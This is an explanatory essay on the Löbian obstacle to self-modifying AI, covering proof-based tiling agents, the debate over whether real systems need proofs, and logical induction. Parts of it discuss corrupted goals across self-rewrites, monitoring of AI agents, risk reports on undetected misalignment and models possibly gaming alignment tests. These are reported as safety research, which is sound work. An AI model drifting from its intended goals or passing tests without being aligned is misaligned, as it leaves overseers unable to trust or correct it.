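# Does the Löbian obstacle matter for real AI systems?

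## What the Löbian obstacle is

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying artificial intelligence. It arises for an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a formal system of logic, that the action will serve its goal. Such an agent cannot in general prove that it is safe to build another agent that works the same way and uses the same logic, even when the safety looks obvious to the people who designed both. The name comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

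Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, released the draft that June. Its announcement, *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), lists the problem among the key open problems on MIRI's agenda. The idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, motivated that agenda. An AI as good as people at AI research could improve itself, the improved version could do the same, and the process might end in machines far more capable than any human. Whoever built the first version would want its goals to persist through these changes.

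In this literature, a successor is an agent that another agent builds, or the later version of itself that an agent becomes by self-modification. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from its successors, so the property persists from one successor to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes serious obstacles in the early work on tiling, which dealt with proof-based agents, to Löb's theorem. The paper turns instead to agents that maximize expected utility.

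### The toy agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest agent lives in a deterministic world that it knows completely. It has a goal G, which an outcome either satisfies or does not. It also has a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) or ZFC (the usual axioms for set theory), together with a description of the world. The agent takes an action b only if it proves in T that b leads to G.

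Building a successor is also an action, so the same rule covers it. This looks like a good safeguard, because the agent will not give itself a different goal if it can find no proof that doing so leads to G. A successor with the same goal and the same rule should pass. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, the researcher Benja Fallenstein says one would expect the agent to reason that the new version will act only when it has proved that the outcome is good, so whatever it does will turn out well.

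Written out, that reasoning has three lines.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that for every action b, if the successor takes b, then T proves "b leads to G".
2. For every action b, if T proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.
3. Therefore, for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.

Line 1 is a fact about a program, so the agent can establish it by inspection. The agent needs line 3 before it may build the successor. The problem is line 2, which consists of one statement of the form □φ → φ for each action, where □φ means "T proves φ". The full collection of such statements, one for every sentence φ in the language, is called the soundness schema for T.

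People who give an agent the theory T presumably accept line 2, since they would have picked a different theory if they doubted T's theorems. But the agent acts only on what T proves, so it can use line 2 only if line 2 is itself a theorem of T.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. If such a theory proves □φ → φ, it already proves φ.

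T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when φ is already a theorem of T. One might have expected T to prove it for every φ, including the many sentences whose truth T leaves open. The proof uses a self-referential sentence similar to the liar paradox's "this sentence is false". Standard techniques produce a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, meaning "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument then goes as follows.

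1. T proves L → (□L → φ), from the way L is built.
2. T can prove that it proves line 1, and it can carry provability across an implication. This gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, because whatever is provable is provably provable. With line 2 this gives □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. With line 3, T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is just L, so T proves L. Hence T proves □L as well.
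6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

For the toy agent, φ is the sentence "b leads to G". If T proved line 2 of the agent's reasoning, it would prove "b leads to G" for every action b, including pouring water over the computer. A rule that requires such a proof before each action would then allow every action. If T could also prove that some action fails, T would be inconsistent. A sensible designer would therefore choose a T that does not prove line 2, but then the agent cannot use this argument to approve its successor.

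The obstacle also arises for agents that are uncertain about the world and whose goals can be met by degrees. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to what it will observe and pursues expected utility. One part of the agent, a clever but not wholly reliable suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of some fallback, such as doing nothing. The other part, a verifier, checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. The designers can see that this agent never does worse than the fallback, assuming that the theorems of T are true. The agent cannot conclude the same about a successor with the same two parts, because it lacks that assumption. Adding the assumption to T as an axiom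 would let T prove the absurd conclusion that no action is worse than the successor's fallback.

The same paper uses an example to show how such an axiom would affect behaviour. An agent's goal is that someone press a certain button at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same state. With the axiom, it can reason that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button gets pressed anyway. Since its proofs are sound, it concludes that waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete the reasoning, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents this failure, and a way around it that lets the paradox back in is no improvement.

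### The retreat to weaker theories

Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove it. This suggests a way around the obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss. The construction starts with a theory T(0). T(1) is T(0) plus the soundness schema for T(0), T(2) is T(1) plus the soundness schema for T(1), and so on.

An agent that uses T(3) can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T(2). The agent reads the successor's code and proves that it takes b only if T(2) proves "b leads to G". One of the axioms of T(3) is that if T(2) proves this sentence, the sentence is true. The agent can therefore conclude that b leads to G, for every b the successor might take. It could also approve a successor that uses T(1) or T(0), since T(3) contains the soundness schemas for those as well. The T(2) successor can then approve agents that use T(1) or T(0), and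 an agent with T(1) can approve only one with T(0). An agent with T(0) can't approve any successor this way, so the longest possible line starting from T(3) is three rewrites.

Starting higher in the tower only delays the end. Fallenstein and Soares start from T(7) and get seven rewrites. Extending the tower into the infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

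A second problem, which may be worse for a theory of self-improvement, is that each agent in the line can prove less than the agent that built it. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut, and every strategy eventually wins. If T(0) is Peano arithmetic, it proves this for hydras of any one given height but not for all heights at once. T(1) does prove the general statement, so an agent that steps down from T(1) to T(0) gives up results of this kind. An agent can't step up to a stronger theory either. The stronger theory proves everything that T proves, so if T could prove the stronger theory sound, it would also prove its own soundness, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

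### Why the agent cannot check each action itself

The agent needs the soundness schema only because it relies on proofs it has not seen. Löb's theorem does not prevent it from proving "b leads to G" for a particular action b. If the agent knew the only three actions its successor would ever take, it could prove for itself that each leads to G and approve the successor without assuming that T is sound.

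The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, rules this out. Under this principle, an agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. As Fallenstein and Soares explain in the abstract of a technical report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict in detail what its smarter successors would do would already be as smart as they are. To check every action in advance, the agent would have to do all of the successor's thinking for every situation the successor might meet, and then there would be little point in building it.

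So the agent has to reason about the successor in general terms. It can prove, for instance, that the successor's motors never move until a verifier has accepted a proof, but it cannot list the movements. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference wiki, gives the example of a chess-player that can model itself. The player can't know what its further thoughts will be, but it would not spend another minute thinking if it expected them to aim at losing the game. It keeps thinking because it expects them to aim at winning. The toy agent needs a formal version of this reliance on purpose, which is line 2.

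Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One allows an endless line of successors that never falls below a fixed strength, but one version of the theory it uses proves that standard set theory is contradictory. They thought these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities should make decisions at all.

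Fallenstein found a more promising construction in the same year, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements, which includes claims that a computation could check moment by moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent with the first theory can therefore approve an unlimited series of rewrites, as long as it states its goal in that form. Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

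### How it differs from undecidability

The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem from undecidability. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, and it follows from related results that some safe programs have no proof of safety in T. An agent can work around this limit by rejecting any design it cannot prove safe and choosing from the rest, much as engineers who need verified software write it in a style that makes the proofs manageable.

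The Löbian obstacle arises even for a successor that should be among the easiest to approve, such as one that has the same goal, rule and theory as its maker and differs only in running on a faster chip. More time to search would not help, because T does not prove line 2 if T is consistent and the safety test excludes anything. Fallenstein and Soares describe the problem as a failure to justify "even clearly safe rewrites". They add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile, has the same difficulty when it evaluates a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory.

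In another respect, the obstacle is the narrower of the two limits. The agent can still approve any successor whose behaviour it can verify directly, such as a device that only performs one harmless action. But it cannot approve another reasoner on the ground that the reasoner proves things before it acts.

MIRI did not expect real systems to work like the toy agent. It wrote in a 2015 abstract that real-world agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post that announced the 2013 draft, concedes that the content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein nevertheless gave two reasons to think the problem relevant. The first was that an AI must run a very low risk of error at each rewrite to keep its goals through billions of them, and formal proof is the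 only known way to reach that confidence. The second was that Löb's theorem is only one of many diagonal arguments, proofs that use a self-referring statement to show that a system cannot fully describe or verify itself, and that similar arguments apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning.

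## Whether self-improving AI needs proofs

The main argument that the Löbian obstacle matters for real systems is that a self-improving AI needs extreme confidence at each rewrite. Fallenstein's version, in the interview with MIRI, has four premises.

1. The AI's goals have to survive billions of rewrites.
2. The chance of corrupting the goals at any one rewrite must therefore be extremely small.
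3. Experiments cannot establish such a small chance, because the AI will eventually act in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand.
4. Formally verified proof is the only known way to become that confident of an abstract claim.

If all four hold, the AI has to prove things about successors that rely on proofs themselves, and Löb's theorem applies.

Fallenstein illustrates the second premise with a target of 99% for the chance that the goals survive. Over a billion rewrites, a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough. The chance that at least one of many events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk is at most 10⁹ × 10⁻¹¹ = 0.01, or 1%, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, a risk of one in a billion per rewrite gives the goals about a 37% chance of surviving, and a risk of one in a million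 gives them practically no chance.

Fallenstein would have the AI prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer, then use probabilities and error correction to deal with faults in real hardware. Some of the theorems would be modest, such as a limit on how long an image-processing algorithm takes to run. The AI could learn from experience how well that algorithm recognises images, because it could recover from mistakes there. She would not let it rely on experience in the same way for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

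### How many rewrites there would be

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested bounding the risk with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose designers could give each version of an AI a nonnegative danger score. The first version scores 0.01, and a score of 1 means the AI has lost its goals. If no rewrite raises the expected score, then by a standard inequality the chance of ever reaching 1 is at most 1%, however many rewrites follow.

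Fallenstein accepted this as a more flexible version of her calculation, since it allows larger risks at some steps. It still requires confidence, because a total risk of 1% spread over a billion rewrites averages one in 100 billion per rewrite, and someone has to establish that the expected score does not rise.

Paul Christiano, who had contributed a result on probability and self-reference to MIRI's workshops, thinks "tens" of rewrites is a more accurate figure than billions. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that bugs are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI. After that point, a few changes would improve the AI's design ability so much that earlier work would become obsolete. For example, ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13.

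With only ten changes, a 99% chance that all of them succeed allows each a one in 1,000 risk of failure. With fifty, it allows each a risk of one in 5,000. Each change would be a package of many smaller ones, but Christiano expects the failures of related changes to be highly correlated, so counting every small edit as a separate risk exaggerates the danger. He also estimates that waiting to assemble a 30% improvement before deploying it would slow progress by less than a quarter.

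On this view, the later rewrites still happen, but AIs that are better at the work than people will do them. This helps only if those AIs still have the intended goals.

### What experiments can establish

Steinhardt and Fallenstein argued at more length in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI at the time. One commenter suggested doing without proofs. The AI would simulate a proposed successor in many sampled environments and look for those in which the old and new programs behave differently. It would never need to prove that its successor reasons soundly, so Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle.

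Simulation avoids the theorem, but it cannot reach Fallenstein's standard of confidence. If a successor passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion flawless trials for every rewrite. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions the AI will meet. Fallenstein was concerned with how an early rewrite would behave after the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having comparable resources.

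Christiano has more faith in ordinary testing. He worries most about errors that stay hidden, where a program keeps behaving almost exactly as intended while pursuing a slightly different aim. He thinks programmers can avoid these much more easily than bugs in general. Earlier versions of a system can also monitor their successors, and one unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. This approach depends on catching corrupted goals while someone can still correct them, whereas Fallenstein wants assurance before the system rewrites itself.

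### Whether only proof gives enough confidence

Steinhardt gave two counterexamples to the idea that Löb's theorem would cause problems for a practical AI. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into the theorem, and computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable. Fallenstein answered that undecidability is a different problem. She agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his brain making billions of small changes to itself. Unless the emulation used formal proofs, she expected it either to end up with different values or to stop early because it could not be sure enough of the next step.

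Steinhardt then sketched a method in which the AI replaces the routine that chooses its actions only if it can prove that the new routine will do better from some point on. No algorithm can settle that question for every possible routine, but the AI can propose a routine that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every move between regions that the new routine might make. The result is a finite automaton, which is simple enough for a program to settle such questions. Steinhardt conceded that this method would reject some safe designs, but he did not think the restriction was serious.

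Fallenstein replied that if each AI builds the next, the millionth may use design principles that neither the first AI nor its human makers could understand. Nobody can check that design in detail at the start. One can only argue that the millionth AI is safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI needs the same argument, so it has to trust conclusions that its successors will reach by proofs it has not seen.

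Another commenter gives the example of an AI that controls a cake-baking robot arm, with a safety module that vetoes any plan that might press a button that kills a puppy. The AI may also edit its own code, subject to the same veto. Suppose it wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. If the module only checks whether a change preserves the AI's behaviour, it can approve the swap by proving that both routines give the same output, without having to establish whether its own theory is sound. But a change that makes the AI better at planning will alter its actions, so the module can't approve it by proving that behaviour stays the same.

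Christiano agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of Christiano's own result. But he thought Steinhardt had missed a real gap, because no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason this way, so there was something left to understand. Christiano was content with justified beliefs about an algorithm from any source, including past experience, and did not insist on proof.

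By the end of the exchange, Steinhardt and Fallenstein had narrowed their disagreement. Steinhardt thought that some way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, would probably avoid the obstacle and be safe enough. Fallenstein considered this possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI developers would find it by accident. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had no concrete example of a realistic system that runs into the obstacle. Fallenstein said that she couldn't write one down because she couldn't write down any general AI that works in the real world.

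Her fourth premise also depends heavily on what proofs can establish. A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, and a claim such as "this AI design won't destroy the world" needs assumptions about the world as well as the program. A proof might give extreme confidence that a successor keeps a particular piece of code, but it cannot give the same confidence that the code will have good effects.

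### Leaving the problem to a capable AI

Christiano also argues that even if the problem is real, it may not need solving in advance. An AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as people do could estimate how good it would be to build a particular successor, just as it estimates anything else. It would not predictably rate the successor too high or too low, so it would strike a sensible balance between caution and speed. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can leave it to such an AI.

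This argument depends largely on the assumption that the AI shares our values. Developers who cannot tell whether an AI has the right values cannot safely ask it to judge its successors.

Christiano's view influenced a 2016 assessment by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was considering support for MIRI. The papers it reviewed included *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They built a version of the retreat to weaker theories in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. A program that assumes that n extremely large infinite sets exist can approve a successor that assumes n − 1 of them, and each later successor assumes one fewer.

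In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called this an important milestone and, as far as the expert knew, the first such tower in a general-purpose logic on a computer, but noted that nobody had yet tried it on a self-updating program. Two internal reviewers doubted that the underlying problem was real. One agreed with Christiano and thought the problem was unlikely to affect probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability as people do, but added that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not engaged with the question seriously. The other expected future AIs to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it is useful.

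MIRI's Nate Soares conceded in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid similar trouble, and pointed to MIRI's forthcoming work on logical induction. But he denied that relying on heuristics was enough to remove the problem, arguing that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

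How much this proves depends on what the heuristics approximate. An AI that trusts its successors because earlier ones turned out well does not approximate the toy agent, and Christiano thinks people trust themselves because of this kind of track record. Soares thought the main disagreement was instead about how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

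### How developers approve successors now

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving program that replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, they call such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the underlying model's training.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the modified agent on programming tasks. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even those that score worse than their parents, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. The system is most likely to choose high scorers with few descendants as the next parents.

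After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed fixed, and the agents could not change the procedure that selects parents. Versions of the system without self-improvement, or without the archive of earlier agents, did worse.

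The experiment is good evidence that an AI can improve itself without proofs, but weak evidence about whether it keeps its goals, because the tests measured programming skill. Even a perfect score on a thousand tasks would only rule out failure rates above roughly one in 300. For safety, Zhang and colleagues relied on human oversight and on isolating the agents from other systems.

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made these ratings and rated none of the work as fully autonomous.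 An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions that AI agents attempted in August. That figure does not measure corrupted goals, so it cannot be compared with Fallenstein's one in 100 billion, but it shows a company relying on catching bad actions as they occur.

Anthropic's arguments for safety are likewise matters of degree. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have pervasive, severe misalignment (goals or behaviour badly at odds with what it intended) that has gone unnoticed. For unnoticed severe misalignment limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. Its case against pervasive misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier models, the kind of evidence Christiano favours. Anthropic also warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, a present-day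 form of Fallenstein's third premise.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. The researcher Ajeya Cotra adds that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests.

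Developers therefore build successors without proofs and without the confidence that Fallenstein asked for. This counts against any prediction that self-improvement would stall for lack of proofs. But her argument was about keeping goals intact over a very long series of changes, which a few years of development with people still in charge cannot test. Anthropic has a similar worry about fully automated self-improvement. According to The Decoder, the company warned that occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control.

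### Machine-written proofs

In the 2013 interview, Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly in practice, partly because the computations become intractable and partly because people must spend many hours writing a correct specification, the formal statement of what a system should do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to handle this because they would be smarter than people and would not tire of long chains of dull lemmas.

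She was right about the dull lemmas. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that earlier large projects in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. OpenAI produced a full Lean version of its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI also released a Lean proof refuting the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems.

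Machine-checked proofs still depend on the checker and on the statement it is given to check. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI. Trusting a checker is a practical problem similar to the toy agent's, but people can handle it by testing and repairing the checker.

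Specifying what to prove is harder. Mathematicians can state the exponential-time hypothesis in a line or two and compare the formal version with the informal one. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper, but readers can see that it still refutes the hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what it would mean for a system like Claude to keep its goals through a rewrite, so an AI that writes proofs quickly would still have to work out which theorem would show that its successor is safe.

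## Whether probabilistic reasoning removes the obstacle

An AI that acts on probabilities does not need a proof before each action, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. But it may still have to reason about its own future beliefs, and diagonal arguments limit what any reasoner can consistently believe about itself. These limits restrict a probabilistic reasoner much less than they do the toy agent.

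### Sentences about one's own probabilities

In 2013, Yudkowsky gave an example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If a reasoner assigns it less than 30% and knows this, then it knows that the statement is true and should assign 100%. If the reasoner assigns 30% or more and knows this, then it knows that the statement is false and should assign 0%. No probability works, so a reasoner with consistent probabilities cannot always know exactly what they are.

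The logician Alfred Tarski had used a similar argument in the 1930s to prove that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can describe its own probabilities as long as it gives up exactness. Their reflection principle holds for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

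If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The first P is the probability the reasoner actually assigns. The P inside the quotation marks is part of a sentence about that probability, written in the reasoner's own language. So the reasoner is certain of its probability for φ to any number of decimal places, but it may not know the exact value.

For Yudkowsky's sentence, the solution is a probability of exactly 30%. The reasoner is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that the true value is slightly under 30%. That matches the probability it assigns to the sentence, so its beliefs are consistent.

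The proof that such an assignment exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute the assignment. Yudkowsky therefore did not consider the Löbian obstacle solved. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

A commenter on his post suggested one reason the second might be difficult. An agent can take $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is like Yudkowsky's but with a threshold of 10%, so it has a probability of 10% and the gamble is worth about $9. But the reflection principle seems to permit an agent that is sure it won't gamble and thinks the sentence would probably be true if it did. This agent takes the $5 and never finds out that it was wrong.

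The procrastination paradox also returns in Christiano's logic. Each agent in an endless line can be certain that someone will press the button, although none of them ever does. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* mentions a proof of this and shows the same failure in a later construction derived from that logic.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down

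Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, examined in 2013 whether Löb's theorem has a probabilistic counterpart. He replaced "the system proves φ" with "the system's probability for φ is at least 1 − a", where a is a small number. Under this counterpart, a system that proves "if my probability for φ is at least 1 − a, then φ" would also prove φ.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem almost works. Suppose the system proves "if my probability for φ is at least 90%, then φ". Let L be the sentence "if my probability for this sentence is at least 95%, then φ".

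1. Suppose that the system's probability for L is at least 96%.
2. The system knows its own probabilities only approximately, so it cannot be sure of the 96%. But it can be almost certain of something slightly weaker, namely that its probability for L is at least 95%.
3. L and the claim in line 2 together imply φ. The system's probability for φ is therefore at least about 96%, which is more than 90%.
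4. By the starting assumption, φ follows. So the system has proved "if my probability for L is at least 96%, then φ".

In the original proof, the sentence in line 4 would be L, and the rest would follow immediately. Here L has 95% where line 4 has 96%. The system has proved nothing about the case where its probability for L is between 95% and 96%, so it cannot conclude L. The gap can be arbitrarily small, but closing it would require the exact self-knowledge that Yudkowsky's sentence rules out.

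This shows only that the familiar proof fails, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem itself. Let φ be "0 = 1". The system can disprove φ, so it can prove that its probability for φ is below, say, 1%, and therefore not at least 90%. Since a false statement implies anything, it can also prove "if my probability for φ is at least 90%, then φ". The theorem would then imply that the system can prove 0 = 1, which it can disprove.

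A probabilistic system can establish that it gives "0 = 1" a low probability, whereas Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. Probabilistic reasoning therefore removes the barrier, but an agent still needs a way to compute good probabilities for mathematical claims.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to work out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%, even though the digit is not random. But if the digit is 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a consistent reasoner to be as sure of it as of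 1 + 1 = 2.

Before 2016, MIRI had separate methods for two parts of the problem of logical uncertainty. One made probabilities respect logical relations between sentences that nobody had proved yet, and the other used statistical patterns such as the frequencies of digits. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, doing both at once was difficult.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) achieved this by treating probabilities as market prices. Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a 70% probability that day. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover slowly releases theorems.

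A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Its running time can grow each day, but no faster than a polynomial in the day number. It can trade sentences without interpreting them. For example, if a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1.

A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only a limited amount before the theorem-prover confirms the sentence, and gains 50 cents a day after that. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

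Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Their algorithm lists all the traders, limits their budgets and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

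Self-referring sentences could have made this search impossible. Consider a share that pays $1 if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise would leave no price at which trading stops. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that at some price they neither buy nor sell. Over time, the inductor's price for such a sentence approaches the threshold in the sentence. For Yudkowsky's example, the price approaches 30%, as in the 2013 theory, but now an algorithm computes it.

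A logical inductor can also learn to trust formal theories. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of length f(n) or less leads to a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. It learns the same about ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent, whereas the toy agent could trust only theories weaker than its own. But the inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, because its probability for that claim settles strictly between 0 and 1.

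### The self-trust theorem

Trusting a formal theory is different from trusting one's own future judgment. Garrabrant and colleagues cover the latter with their self-trust theorem. Let φₙ be the sentence that the reasoner considers on day n, let m be some later day and let pₙ be a threshold such as 0.9. Let Wₙ be a number that is 0 if the reasoner's probability for φₙ on day m is at or below pₙ, 1 if it is clearly above pₙ, and something in between if it is only just above. Then:

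Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ)

Here Eₙ is the reasoner's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out.

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that its later probability for φ will be clearly above 0.9, and no chance that it will be only just above. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the reasoner must give a probability of at least about 18% to "φ is true and my later probability for it is above 0.9". Dividing by 20% gives a conditional probability of at least about 0.9. If the reasoner learned now that it would later be more than 90% sure of φ, it would already be at least about 90% sure. This holds even if it currently thinks φ is unlikely.

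The proof uses another property of logical inductors, which is that the reasoner's current expectations match what it expects to believe later, even after weighting by Wₙ. The left side is therefore approximately the expected value of its later probability for φₙ multiplied by Wₙ. That later probability is above pₙ whenever Wₙ is above zero, so the product is at least pₙ × Wₙ, which gives the right side.

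The gradual threshold is necessary. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) discusses an older principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that a reasoner who learns its later probability for φ will be exactly a should give φ probability a now. The principle fails when φ is the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so a sensible reasoner who learns this should give φ a probability near zero. A logical inductor does so, but if it learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5.

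The self-trust theorem resembles the soundness schema that the toy agent needed, but each part is weaker.

| | Soundness schema | Self-trust theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner supposes | T proves φ, by a proof of any length | Its probability for φ will be above p on a particular later day |
| What it concludes | φ is true | φ has a probability of at least about p |
| Form of the link | A theorem of T | A conditional probability |
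| Sentences covered | Every sentence | Sequences that a fast program can write out |
| Accuracy | Exact | Approximate, with errors that shrink to zero |

A logical inductor gives φ a high probability conditional on its later probability for φ being above 0.9, which leaves up to a 10% chance that φ is false. Löb's theorem does not apply here because the inductor doesn't have to prove that φ is true whenever that condition holds.

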